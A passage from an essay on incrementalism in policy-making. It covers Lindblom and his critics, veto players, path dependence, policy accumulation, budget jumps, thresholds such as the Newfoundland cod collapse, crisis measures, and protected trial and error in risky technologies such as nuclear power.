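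The official also needs a basis for his rough estimates. If another country has tried the seventh policy, he can use its results. If nobody has, he must rely on theory, and Popper's objection about lack of experience applies again. But the estimates only have to be accurate enough to show him where to look more closely.

Etzioni (2016), in *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, distinguishes fundamental decisions, which set the direction, from incremental ones, which prepare for fundamental decisions or work out their details. The method includes rules for dividing effort between the two levels and for changing the division as the situation changes. A health ministry might spend most of its time on small improvements and survey a wider range of policies when the improvements stop helping.

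*Planning in Dutch cultural policy* (Blokland, 1993) examines the Dutch government's attempt at something like this in its arts policy. Arts grants had grown piecemeal through lobbying, and officials seldom weighed music against film or established institutions against new ones. From 1988, the minister had to present a document every four years setting out the general aims of cultural policy, together with a plan of grants. Parliament hoped the document would start a public debate about Dutch culture, and the grants were supposed to follow from that debate.

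In 1992 the Arts Council, which advised the minister, published 1,040 pages of advice on 316 grant applications. According to Blokland, institutions in danger of losing their grants dominated the media discussion from then on. The minister's document said little about the fundamental values of Dutch society or about related fields such as education. Parliament hardly ever departed from the Council's proposals.

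The four-year grants gave theatres and orchestras enough security to take artistic risks. But they were also contracts that a new minister could not revise alone, so the government might have to wait years to correct a mistake. The Dutch case is one example from a small part of the budget. It suggests that a broad survey is easier to write than to use, because the people with the most at stake will argue about their own grants.

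In 1979 Lindblom recommended a looser remedy, which was to supplement incremental analysis with broad, speculative and sometimes utopian thinking about possible futures. This thinking need not be complete or precise. It is meant to suggest possibilities that nobody would reach by adjusting present policy, and officials can keep comparing small changes in the meantime. Etzioni wanted the wide survey to guide fundamental decisions, whereas Lindblom mainly wanted a better supply of ideas.

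Officials at the third policy who have imagined the eighth will still find that the next small change makes things worse. They can often avoid this dip by trying the eighth policy on a few people, at least where a small trial can show how it would work at full size. A city could pay every household in one street a guaranteed income, which would be a radical change in policy but would affect few people. Local search limits how far a policy departs from the present one, but limiting how many people it affects often does more to contain the damage.

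### What survived of Lindblom's theory

Twenty years after his model, Bendor returned to Lindblom in *Incrementalism*. Lindblom's full method had almost disappeared by then, but three of its parts were flourishing, especially in computer science and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run complex operations). Bendor called these parts the "Big Three". They are local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds. He thought scholars had misread Lindblom's 1959 article, which was applied theory meant to help people solve problems.

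Bendor found in 1995 that the claimed advantage of local search often fails, but he still considers it worth having as one tool among several. Clausen (2015), in *Jonathan Bendor*, an article from Stanford's business school, explains his reasoning. Radically different options are hard to evaluate, and new ones are easier to design if they resemble something that already exists. Bendor recommends combining local search with other tools, such as splitting up a problem, imitating organisations that have solved it, and recombining ideas from different fields. He rejects Lindblom's view that people must choose between two fixed methods.

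Success in computing is limited evidence about government, because a program that gets stuck can easily start again somewhere else. In the row of nine policies, a search that always moves to its best neighbour reaches the 9 from five of the nine starting points, so three random starts will find it about 91 per cent of the time. A government can start only from the policy it already has.

In Clausen's account, Bendor imagines a hospital whose patients keep missing appointments. A team that includes a doctor, a statistician and an administrator, and later a patient and a receptionist, divides up the problem. The team finds that reminders work better 24 hours before an appointment than 72 hours before, which a hospital could discover by small adjustments alone. But some patients miss appointments because they have nobody to look after their children, and changing the reminders will not help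 them. For these patients, the team borrows an idea from exercise clubs and opens a crèche.

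## Whether small steps protect the status quo

A government with a better policy in mind must get it past ministries, parties and interest groups, whereas a hospital that thinks of opening a crèche can usually go ahead. Some of the government's own officials may also prefer to leave things alone, and critics have long suspected that muddling through gives them an excuse to do so.

In a 1964 article, "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?", the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that small steps protect the status quo. He accepted that Lindblom had described much of what officials do, but objected to telling them that it was also good practice, because most organisations already resist new ideas. In his view, the method works only under three conditions: present policies give tolerable enough results that small changes are sufficient, the problems stay much the same over time,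 and so do the means of dealing with them.

The treatment of tuberculosis did not meet the last condition. Until the late 1940s, health departments relied largely on rest in sanatoria, and an official could sensibly compare this year's number of beds with last year's. Then effective drugs arrived, and over the next two decades most sanatoria closed or were converted to other uses. Officials' experience of adding and removing beds did not help them decide what to do about the drugs.

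Dror's condition was that results be tolerable to policymakers and the social groups they rely on, so a country could meet it while a minority lived very badly. Callander's model gives Dror some support, because in it the best first step is larger the further a country is from its target. But Dror had no measurements of how Lindblom's article affected officials, and those who want to do nothing have other excuses, such as asking for a complete study first.

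### Blame the vetoes

Lindblom replied in 1979 that critics were blaming small steps for a lack of change that vetoes had caused. In American politics, a committee, either chamber of Congress, the president or a court can stop a proposal, and he thought large corporations had a veto too. These vetoes stop small changes as well as large ones. He also argued that frequent small steps can add up to rapid change. Social Science Works likewise points out that a preference for small changes implies nothing about their pace or direction.

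A programme that grows by 5 per cent a year is 165 per cent larger after twenty years, a much bigger change than a single increase of 50 per cent at the end of that period. Small steps may also attract less opposition. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom thought they could sometimes "smuggle" changes into a political system. But small steps add up only if they go in the same direction. If governments expand the programme by 5 per cent one year and cut it by 5 per cent the next, and keep alternating, it is about 2.5 per cent smaller after twenty years.

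The political scientist George Tsebelis later built a theory of policy change around vetoes, summarised by Michael Atkinson in *Lindblom's lament*. The more people or parties who can block a change, and the further apart their views, the fewer alternatives they will all accept. Suppose that workers pay 5 per cent of their wages into a pension scheme and that three coalition partners would prefer 3, 4 and 8 per cent. Each accepts only a change that brings the rate closer to its own figure. The partner that wants 8 per cent blocks any cut, even one of a tenth of a percentage point, and the other two block any rise. If the partner that wants 8 per cent leaves the coalition, the other two can agree on any rate between 3 and 5 per cent.

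This example supports Lindblom, because making the proposal smaller does not get it past a veto. Tsebelis himself wrote that countries with many veto players "will engage in only incremental policy changes". Atkinson notes, however, that the theory actually predicts long periods without change, followed by a significant change once every player accepts one. He also finds the theory rather mechanical, since real coalition partners bargain, and a party may accept a loss on pensions to keep the government together.

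Lindblom's reply is weaker when it comes to his own test of agreement. The old pension rate stays in place until all three partners agree on a new one. Where vetoes are common, present policy therefore has an advantage unrelated to its merits. Lindblom ended *Politics and Markets* (1977) by calling the spread of veto points a pivotal threat to democracy and mutual adjustment, but he never worked out what his official should do about it.

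### When officials refuse even a small step

Vetoes cannot explain why officials who are free to act sometimes leave a bad policy alone. Atkinson points out that Lindblom's method assumes such officials will change something. In 1990, Lindblom complained that public enlightenment was like a train that "arrives at each stop late", and blamed inequality, indoctrination and conformity. Atkinson adds people's tendency to favour the status quo, citing evidence from behavioural economics.

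People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In some experiments, most people would not stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30, so they turned down bets that would have gained them almost $10 on average. An official who compares a reform with present policy may likewise give the reform's losses too much weight. He may also feel bound to continue the present programme because of what it has already cost, much as Popper's utopian planner feels bound by past sacrifices.

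People also judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. Atkinson describes parents who preferred not to vaccinate a child when the disease would kill 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine fewer than 5. Having to answer for a decision can strengthen this tendency. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people whether to release a drug that was beneficial overall but might have lethal side effects. Those who had to justify their answer resisted releasing it. A minister is in a similar position, since newspapers can easily name people harmed by her reform but will struggle to find those harmed by inaction.

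Even voters who judge losses and gains correctly may reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Atkinson cites a model of this by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. In an invented example, a trade reform would bring 60 of 100 workers $10 a week each and cost the other 40 workers $10 a week each. Forty of the winners know who they are. The remaining 60 workers know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose $3.33 a week, and they vote the reform down by 60 to 40. If the government had imposed the reform, 60 workers would now vote to keep it. A trial would help only if it showed the uncertain workers which group they were in. Atkinson's real example is the North American Free Trade Agreement, where it took a large step to turn hostility into support.

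The psychological evidence comes mostly from individuals, often in laboratories, and Atkinson admits that it is dangerous to extrapolate too far from it. Leaving a policy alone can also be sensible when changing it is expensive. Disliking losses does not always make people cautious, because they often take risks to avoid a loss they already face.

Atkinson does not conclude that small steps are to blame, and thinks trial and error may be the best way to tempt reluctant officials into changing anything. This seems right for officials who fear blame for a disaster, since a trial in one district limits how large the disaster can be. But if nobody holds them responsible for leaving things as they are, doing nothing will still look safer than a trial.

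### Steps that are hard to take back

*Assessing incrementalism* points out that Lindblom did not clearly distinguish repairing an error from returning to the earlier policy. In 1965, he used the example of a traffic engineer who makes a series of streets one-way to ease congestion. If the plan fails, the engineer can change the signs back within a week. But if he waits five years, shopkeepers will have chosen their premises for the passing traffic, and families will have bought houses on streets that became quiet. They will fight to keep the one-way system, so he may have to repair its faults with new measures instead of undoing it.

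Lindblom's claim that small steps are easy to reverse is in tension with his claim that they add up to large changes. *Assessing incrementalism* argues that going back gets harder as the steps accumulate, even if it is done one step at a time.

This is a case of path dependence. The term can mean just that history matters, but Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses it more narrowly for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. This happens because the present course becomes more attractive relative to the alternatives, so switching becomes harder over time.

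He illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportions settle, but nobody can predict at what level, and early draws matter far more than later ones. Adding a red ball to the original pair raises the red share from a half to two thirds, while adding one to 50 red and 50 black balls raises it only to 50.5 per cent. If the first three draws are all red, which happens a quarter of the time, red has about a 94 per cent chance of ending up in the majority.

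Pierson argues that in such processes, small accidents at the start don't cancel out, changing course becomes harder with time, and the final result may be worse than one that people could have chosen earlier. He thinks politics is especially prone to these processes, partly because political institutions are designed to resist change and people in power can use their authority to gain more of it. If he is right, a reformer should take the most care over the first steps, even though they look the least important.

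The urn exaggerates the problem, because nobody takes a ball out, whereas governments sometimes repeal popular policies. Britain gave tax relief on mortgage interest for decades, and millions of households had planned around it. Governments then cut the rate of relief in stages during the 1990s and ended it in 2000. Falling interest rates softened the loss, and by the end little relief was left to defend. Small steps can therefore also end a policy that nobody could have abolished overnight.

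### How a programme becomes a patchwork

When a policy is too hard to replace, politicians often add another rule to deal with its faults. The American political scientist Steven Teles calls the result a kludge, a word borrowed from computing. In a passage quoted in the magazine America, he describes one as "an inelegant patch" that deals with an unexpected problem and still works with the rest of the system.

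Fixes that are each sensible can combine into a bad system. In an invented benefit system, a worker pays 20 cents in income tax and loses 40 cents of housing benefit for each extra dollar earned. When parents complain about the cost of childcare, the government adds a grant that falls by 30 cents per extra dollar. After a cold winter, it adds a heating allowance that falls by 20 cents. Then a newspaper reports that people lose money by working longer hours, so the government adds a bonus of 15 cents per dollar earned.

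| Rules in force | Kept from an extra $100 of earnings |
|---|---|
| Income tax and housing benefit | $40 |
| Childcare grant added | $10 |
| Heating allowance added | −$10 |
| Work bonus added | $5 |

To avoid checking everyone's income several times, the drafters gave the newer payments only to households that already received housing benefit. A minister who wants to replace housing benefit now has to rewrite four laws instead of the original one, or families will lose their childcare grant by accident.

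She could merge the three benefits and the bonus into one payment that falls by 55 cents per dollar, which would leave a worker $25 of every extra $100. But people with higher incomes would then receive it too. If the budget is fixed, families with no earnings would have to receive less, so they have a strong case for keeping the patchwork. Britain attempted a similar reform with Universal Credit, which replaced six benefits. The government originally planned to finish by 2017 but was still moving people onto it in 2024.

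Kawai, Lang and Li (2014), in *The Dynamics of Policy Complexity*, built a mathematical model of this process. Two parties take turns in power, and each rule pushes policy towards one party or the other. Both parties dislike complexity, measured by the total number of rules. But the rules are so entangled that a party cannot pick out the ones it wants to delete. If 60 per cent of all rules favour the left, about 60 per cent of the rules that either party deletes will also favour the left.

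Suppose 60 rules push left and 40 push right, so policy stands 20 points to the left. The left party wants it 30 points to the left, and the right party 30 points to the right. Each party would accept three extra rules to move policy one point its way, and each can add or delete ten rules per turn. If the right party deletes ten rules, it removes about six left rules and four right ones. Policy moves only two points, and the party gains the equivalent of 16 fewer rules. If it adds ten right rules, policy moves ten points and the party gains the equivalent of 20 fewer rules, so it adds. The left party then adds ten left rules for the same reason. This returns policy to where it started, but the country now has 120 rules instead of 100.

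If the same position came from 21 left rules and one right rule, the right party would do better to delete rules, because almost every rule it removed would be one it disliked. In the model, simple policies therefore tend to stay simple, while complicated ones can grow more complicated without limit. With two equally strong parties, this unlimited growth can happen when a party needs longer to move policy from its rival's ideal to its own than it can expect to stay in office. The parties in the example are 60 points apart, so if they can add ten rules a year, the move takes six years. A party that expects four years in power will usually lose office before it has time to simplify the policy.

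Anything that slows legislation prolongs policy change, so vetoes make a patchwork more likely. Lindblom was right to complain about them, but removing them has a drawback. Kawai and colleagues find that the institutions that keep policy simple also let it swing further towards whichever party is in power. Partisan mutual adjustment works best when participants have similar resources, but they also find that evenly balanced parties are the most likely to create a patchwork. The published version of their paper, *Political Kludges* (2018), adds that farsighted parties may deliberately obstruct their opponents.

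The model simplifies a great deal. Governments can often find out which rules depend on which, and in 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks at once, though it later added new ones. In a version of the model with only one party, patchworks never last. The problem therefore comes from political conflict and entangled rules together, and small steps alone would not produce it. Kawai and colleagues cite American health insurance and the tax code as real examples. The tax code has more than four million words, and the Internal Revenue Service estimated that complying with it cost more than $168 billion in 2010, or 15 per cent of tax receipts.

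### Policies that pile up

Democracies seem to add policies much more readily than they remove them. Knill, Steinbacher and Steinebach write in *Sustaining statehood* that existing policies "are rarely abandoned", so the agencies that carry them out risk having too much to do. In *Addition Bias among Policymakers as Driver of Policy Accumulation*, Lenz, Knill and Steinebach trace part of the growth to policymakers' preference for adding things.

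Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022) argue in *On democratic intelligence and failure* that the old debate about incrementalism missed this change over time. Scholars asked whether small steps are good or bad, but the answer may depend on how many policies a country already has and how fragmented its politics has become. A new pollution rule is fairly easy to assess if there are only five others. With 40 rules, there are 780 pairs of rules that might interfere with each other, and an official studying one change can no longer safely assume that the rest of the system will stay the same.

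Accumulation also weakens the feedback that small steps depend on. In *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, Adam, Hurka and colleagues warn of administrative backlogs, agencies that carry out only some of their policies, and evaluations that citizens cannot understand. If an agency quietly stops enforcing a rule for lack of staff, disappointing results are weak evidence that the rule was a bad idea.

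Each new policy may protect someone, so a growing number of policies is not harmful in itself. Much depends on whether administrations grow with them. The European Research Council's *When policies pile up* reports that new policies in Scandinavian countries usually match the capacity to carry them out, while in Italy and France they tend to accumulate faster than administrations can handle. The problem is worse where the people who write policies have little contact with those who implement them.

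Popper and Lindblom both expected governments to correct their earlier steps, so a government that only adds rules is not really following their advice. It could give new rules an expiry date, so that supporters have to win agreement again to keep them. The three coalition partners in the pension example would then need a majority or a bargain to continue the present rate, instead of keeping it by default. But an expiry date can also remove good policies, and a party may threaten to let a policy lapse to win something else.

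### Whether budgets change gradually

Budgets offer a convenient test of Lindblom's description of government because they provide figures every year. In the best-known early test, "A Theory of the Budgetary Process" (1966), Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky compared what each of 56 American agencies outside defence requested from 1947 to 1963 with what Congress gave it.

They found that simple rules described most of these decisions well. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed percentage of last year's appropriation, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request, with some random variation in both. If an agency always asks for 10 per cent more than it received last year and Congress cuts each request by 5 per cent, its budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years. The rules sometimes shifted, especially early in the Eisenhower administration,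 but were stable for long periods.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because most budgets were growing and last year's figure would have been a good guide to this year's even if officials had set budgets by careful and comprehensive analysis. An agency's total can also hide large changes. In 1973, Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp looked at individual programmes of the Atomic Energy Commission and found some rising sharply while others declined.

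Even the evidence for incremental budgeting contained many jumps. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), Wildavsky used Richard Fenno's figures for 37 domestic agencies over twelve years, which gave 444 yearly changes. In 233 cases, just over half, the budget changed by no more than 10 per cent, but in 31 it changed by more than 50 per cent. If the changes had followed a bell curve centred on zero, with the same share of small changes, we would expect fewer than one jump of that size among the 444.

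Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues later found the same pattern on a much larger scale. A 1998 study by Jones, Baumgartner and James True followed American spending from 1947 to 1995, adjusted for inflation and for changes in how the government classified programmes. "A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets" (2009), by a larger group, extended the work to several Western democracies. The researchers pooled the yearly percentage changes in many spending categories and plotted how often each size of change occurred. The plot had a tall, narrow peak of very small changes, few moderate ones, and far more huge changes than the bell curve one would expect if governments constantly made many independent adjustments. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems, though local budgets jumped less than national ones.

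Policy is therefore gradual most of the time, as Lindblom claimed, but his description leaves out the jumps that account for much of the total change. The shortage of moderate changes also casts doubt on his advice. A government that was learning from each step should sometimes find that it needs a moderate correction and make one, but many governments seem to make almost no correction for years and then a very large one.

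### Corrections that arrive late

Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to friction, meaning anything that slows a government's response. Some of it comes from vetoes and legislative procedure, and some from limited attention, since politicians can think seriously about only a few problems at a time. A problem may grow for years while they attend to others, and they may overreact once they turn to it.

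Suppose a hospital's costs rise each year by 3 per cent of its original budget. A government that can adjust the budget easily adds 3 per cent every year. In another country, changing the budget takes so much political effort that nobody tries until the shortfall reaches 15 per cent. The hospital is short by 3, 6, 9 and 12 per cent in the first four years, and receives an increase of 15 per cent in the fifth. Both governments have added the same amount by then, but the second has let patients go without treatment in the meantime. It has also lost four chances to see what a small increase would achieve, so it knows less when it has to make a large one. (Friction can protect people too, by stopping bad changes.)

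Large jumps can happen without delay, however, because wars and epidemics can arrive suddenly, and even a perfectly alert government would then raise spending suddenly. In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen addressed this problem by comparing different stages of American politics. They found the most extreme pattern in budgets, where a change has to get past the most obstacles, and a milder one in measures such as election results and news coverage. Friction should produce this difference, but the measures also differ in many other ways.

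Large policy changes do not always last. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* notes that officials often fall back on small steps when they carry out a sweeping policy, as public attention moves elsewhere. A large change is more likely to last and to work if people have dealt with the issue long enough to agree on what they want and understand how to get it. Years of small steps can provide that experience if someone tracks their results while nobody is demanding a large change.

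## Thresholds, indivisible projects and crises

Some problems grow too quickly for small steps, and others give no clear warning until it is too late to go back. In 1980 the American political scientist Ian Lustick argued that the usefulness of disjointed incrementalism depends on the "task environment", meaning the kind of problem an organisation faces. *Lindblom's lament* summarises three of the conditions he identified in which small steps may be a poor strategy: effects appear suddenly past a threshold, officials cannot divide a decision into manageable pieces, or the budget rules out trial and error. Lindblom had never claimed that his method suited every problem, but he said little about which ones it didn't suit.

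### Thresholds

Lindblom's official predicts the effect of his next step from the effect of the last one. Suppose officials let farms around a lake use 5 tonnes more fertiliser every year. The water stays clear at 40, 45 and 50 tonnes, which suggests that another 5 tonnes will do no harm. At 55 tonnes, algae take over and the fish die. Going back to 50 doesn't help, because the mud on the lake bed now releases nutrients that have built up in it, and the farms may have to cut their use to 20 tonnes before the water clears. The officials had no warning of the threshold from checking the lake after each step.

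*Lindblom's lament* cites the collapse of the cod fishery as a case where a measured, incremental response hardly seems adequate. Canada set yearly catch limits for the cod off Newfoundland and adjusted them as new estimates of the stock came in, much as Lindblom would have advised. The estimates relied partly on how much the trawlers caught per hour. The remaining cod gathered in dense shoals, so hourly catches stayed high while the stock shrank. In July 1992 the government banned commercial cod fishing for what it expected to be two years, and about 30,000 people lost their work. It did not formally end the ban until 2024.

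An official who suspects a threshold can stay well short of it while still taking small steps. But his own record of harmless steps will not make him suspect one. He needs a theory of how lakes or fish stocks behave, or the experience of another country that has already crossed a similar threshold.

Small steps that stop short of a threshold can also hide the benefits of crossing it. A district that raises measles vaccination from 70 to 80 per cent of children protects the extra children but will still have outbreaks. At about 95 per cent the outbreaks die out, which also protects babies too young for the vaccine. Officials who judge the programme by its results at 80 per cent will underestimate the benefit of reaching 95.

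### Projects that come in one piece

A government can buy lorries ten at a time and stop if they break down, but it can't buy a usable tenth of an aircraft carrier. *Lindblom's lament* mentions large weapons purchases as an example of decisions that officials cannot divide into smaller steps. Britain signed contracts for two carriers in 2008. Two years later a new government was looking for savings, but the prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that cancelling the second ship would cost more than building it.

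Whether a government can afford trial and error depends on its wealth as well as on the project. The Philippines began building its only nuclear power station, at Bataan, in 1976 and spent more than $2 billion on it. After the Chernobyl disaster and the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, the new government mothballed the station without starting the reactor. The country finished paying for it in 2007. A richer country might have written off Bataan as a failed trial and tried another design, but the debt left the Philippines little room for a second attempt.

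Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, used the American programme of manned space flight to argue that some policies are indivisible, because they achieve nothing below a minimum scale. Such policies did not fit political scientists' usual assumption that governments hand out benefits piecemeal, in proportion to the power of the people who want them or to how well known their need is. If Congress cuts the road budget by a tenth, the country gets roughly a tenth fewer roads, but a Moon programme with nine tenths of the money it needs cannot land anyone on the Moon.

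Political bargaining can produce the worst result when a project is worthless unless fully funded. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 100 once complete. Supporters want to spend 60, opponents want to spend nothing, and they compromise on 30. The country loses 30 and gains nothing, which is worse than either side's proposal. An official who starts from no programme and considers only small changes will never begin, because every small version of the project loses money.

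Project Apollo fits Schulman's argument in its goal and budget, because Congress had to decide on the whole programme at once. But the engineers could still test it in many small steps. NASA first flew single astronauts in the Mercury capsules, then practised meeting and docking in orbit with the two-man Gemini craft. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the first Apollo crew, and NASA spent 21 months redesigning the spacecraft before flying astronauts in it. Apollo 8 circled the Moon without a lander in December 1968, and Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back up.

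The hurry caused problems later. According to The New Atlantis' *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (2016), successors to the X-15 rocket plane would have taken too long to develop, so NASA put its early astronauts on top of existing intercontinental missiles. Missiles fly only once, and the American space programme settled into launches that were "expendable and expensive". Another essay in The New Atlantis reports that President John F. Kennedy told NASA's administrator he "wasn't that interested in space", and argues that Congress and the public have never been very interested either. This is a serious problem for a programme that needs a minimum scale, because it needs enough support to maintain that scale every year until it finishes, which the Moon race supplied for a while.

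### Why growth punishes delay

Trying something small and waiting for evidence makes sense if the problem stays about the same size in the meantime. (An earlier calculation included the loss from waiting but treated it as fixed.) If cases of a disease double every three days, 100 cases become about 2,500 after two weeks (a factor of 2^(14/3), or about 25) and about 64,500 after four.

Suppose two governments each have 100 cases, doubling every three days. The first takes a mild measure that slows the doubling time to four days, then waits two weeks to see what happens. By then it has about 1,130 cases. The second starts with strict measures that halve the number of cases every week, so after two weeks it has 25. Both then make a mistake that lets cases double every three days again, and both take two weeks to notice. By that time the first government has about 28,700 cases and the second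 has about 635.

The second government can still proceed by small steps, but it starts from strict controls and loosens them. It can reopen schools, then shops, then theatres, and look at the results of each step. When harm grows exponentially, a mistake made while loosening controls does much less damage than one made while tightening them, provided the number of cases has first come down.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how the delay in control measures affected the first wave of COVID-19 in the United States. In "Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States" (2020), they modelled infections in more than 3,000 counties and the movement of people between them, and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020. They then reran it with the fall in transmission that followed the real measures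 moved a week earlier. In this run, there were roughly half as many deaths by 3 May.

Simple doubling every three days would have predicted a larger fall, of about four fifths, but the virus was spreading more slowly than that in many places. The evidence that earlier action would have reduced deaths is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction, which depends on assumptions that nobody can check. People might not have stayed at home as readily a week earlier, when fewer of them had seen anyone fall ill. The model shows the effect of reducing transmission sooner, but doesn't separate the effects of closing schools, closing restaurants and people's own caution. It also stops in early May, so some of the deaths it counts as avoided might only have been delayed.

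### Emergency measures taken in error

When a danger could grow quickly, leaders are tempted to act boldly even though it may not be real. In early 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu that scientists thought was related to the deadly strain of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The epidemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis.

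Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the manufacture of the vaccine and the vaccination of the public as one decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and watched for cases elsewhere. Storing it was risky too, since flu might have spread faster than doctors could give injections. But officials would at least have had to look at the evidence again if they had decided separately when to begin vaccinating.

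Other emergency measures cannot be stopped halfway with so little loss. In November 2020 the Danish government ordered all the country's farmed mink killed, about 15 million animals, after a mutated coronavirus spread from mink to people. Within days the government admitted that it had no legal power to order the killing of healthy mink outside the infected areas. Danes still disagree about whether the cull was necessary. If it was a mistake, nobody could correct it, because the breeding stock was dead.

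Politicians gamble like this partly because they want to look decisive. *Assessing incrementalism* also lists weak institutional restraints and a tendency to see the trouble as the failure of a whole system, such as "the banking system", rather than of a single bank. The article suggests that President Barack Obama's first hundred days may be a model of such a situation, and notes that Dror, an early critic of Lindblom, later studied crisis decisions as a normal part of government.

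A growing danger gives a government reason to impose a measure quickly, but not to keep it once the danger has passed. In September 2001 Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible for that month's terrorist attacks. The authorisation had no expiry date, and two decades later presidents were still citing it to justify operations against groups that had played no part in the attacks. A six-month limit would have let the president act just as quickly, although legislatures sometimes renew such powers out of habit.

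### Trial and error with protection

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two of Lindblom's former assistants at Yale, developed the most useful reply to these difficulties. In *Averting Catastrophe*, they asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. They agreed that ordinary trial and error is unpromising for such technologies. A mistake may affect the whole planet, the harm may last for centuries, and people may not recognise it for decades. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. American companies were also using more than 60,000 chemicals, too many to monitor closely.

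Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that regulators had bungled, but instead found the elements of a sensible system. In this system, regulators protect people against the worst outcome, lean towards caution while they are uncertain, test for dangers instead of waiting for accidents, choose which risks to examine first, and learn from the mistakes that still occur. No agency followed the whole system consistently.

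Deliberate tests can be simple. In the late nineteenth century, beekeepers complained that orchard sprays were killing their bees, and ordinary farming had not settled the dispute. Entomologists enclosed one tree and its bees in netting, which put only those bees at risk, and sprayed the tree as usual. Many of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray after the blossom had fallen.

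Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to the complete system. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and start epidemics. Biologists at first worked under strict rules about which experiments they could do and how securely they had to contain them. After thousands of experiments with no known harm to health, regulators relaxed the rules, and the burden of proof moved to those who still thought the work was dangerous. Controls in the epidemic followed the same order, starting strict and gradually loosening.

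A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because a country that had merely been lucky would have the same record. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that luck might explain the record and that some harm from chemicals might not yet have appeared. They were less hopeful about the greenhouse effect, because reducing that risk would mean changing central parts of people's lives. Lowrance, in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, reviewed their book with the recent Bhopal leak, Chernobyl disaster and loss of the space shuttle Challenger in mind.

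Their system limits the damage from mistakes mainly through regulation. David Collingridge, a British researcher who drew on both Popper and Lindblom, looked for the same protection in the design of the technology itself. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the problem he is best known for. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", because factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology.

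Collingridge thought people could partly escape the dilemma by choosing technologies that limit the damage from mistakes. He advised them to prefer designs they can alter quickly, keep several alternatives available, and avoid spending large sums on any one of them. He identified four warning signs of an inflexible technology: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, tower blocks built from factory-made parts, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

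SpaceX later showed how a design can make errors cheap. It learned to land its rockets by practising with boosters that had already sent customers' cargo on its way to orbit. When a booster crashed, SpaceX lost a machine that any other launch company would have dropped into the sea. It first landed one successfully in December 2015, after several failures.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge firmly concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. As a general rule this goes too far, since it would have ruled out Apollo and most railway tunnels. A better rule would require supporters of an inflexible project to show that it offers enough extra benefit to make up for the harm if the decision proves wrong. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted everyone affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify those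 people or how they could influence powerful companies.

The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have tended to manage risks more effectively when people understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. Engineers who build a new kind of pressure boiler already know that it could burst. But nobody knew that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer until the 1970s, when these chemicals were already in millions of refrigerators and spray cans.

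In *Lindblom's lament*, Atkinson cites Woodhouse and Weiss, who argued in 1992 that incrementalism was not to blame for the failings of policy-making. The case for protected trial and error gives that view some support. Many of the failures in this section happened because officials took small steps without safeguards or large steps that they could not reverse.

### Nuclear power

The history of nuclear power shows that protection can work well, but also that a country can expand a technology too quickly for it to keep up. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the American federal agency in charge of nuclear power, set up a committee of leading scientists under the physicist Edward Teller to judge whether its planned reactors were safe. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the committee first relied on keeping reactors away from people, with an empty zone around each reactor and a second zone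 with no more than 10,000 inhabitants. The Commission had planned to build one fairly large reactor near Chicago, but moved it to a desert in Idaho.

Engineers at a laboratory near Schenectady, New York, wanted to keep their reactor close by, so they proposed to enclose it in a gas-tight steel sphere that would trap the radioactivity after an accident. Submarine designers could not rely on distance or a heavy sphere, so they concentrated on preventing accidents, using backup systems and parts much stronger than necessary. By the late 1950s the Commission required both containment and prevention for reactors on land. Its regulators assumed that people would make errors in design, construction and operation, and tried to ensure that reactors could survive them.

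The largest nuclear reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts of electricity. In 1963 utilities ordered three that were two to three times as powerful, and in 1966 they ordered 21 that were six times as powerful. If the core of such a reactor melted, engineers could no longer guarantee that the containment building would hold. The companies had moved to much larger reactors before anyone had experience with intermediate sizes, and this weakened the protection that had made mistakes tolerable.

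The Commission responded in 1967 by relying more on prevention, which made its work much harder. To judge a containment building, regulators had only to estimate the worst accident it would have to withstand, but to prevent every accident they had to imagine all the ways one might start, and somebody could always think of another. They repeatedly ordered changes to reactors, including some already under construction. Builders needed about 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt for reactors due to open in the early 1970s, and in a 1974 study the Commission expected 8.5 hours for those due in the early 1980s.

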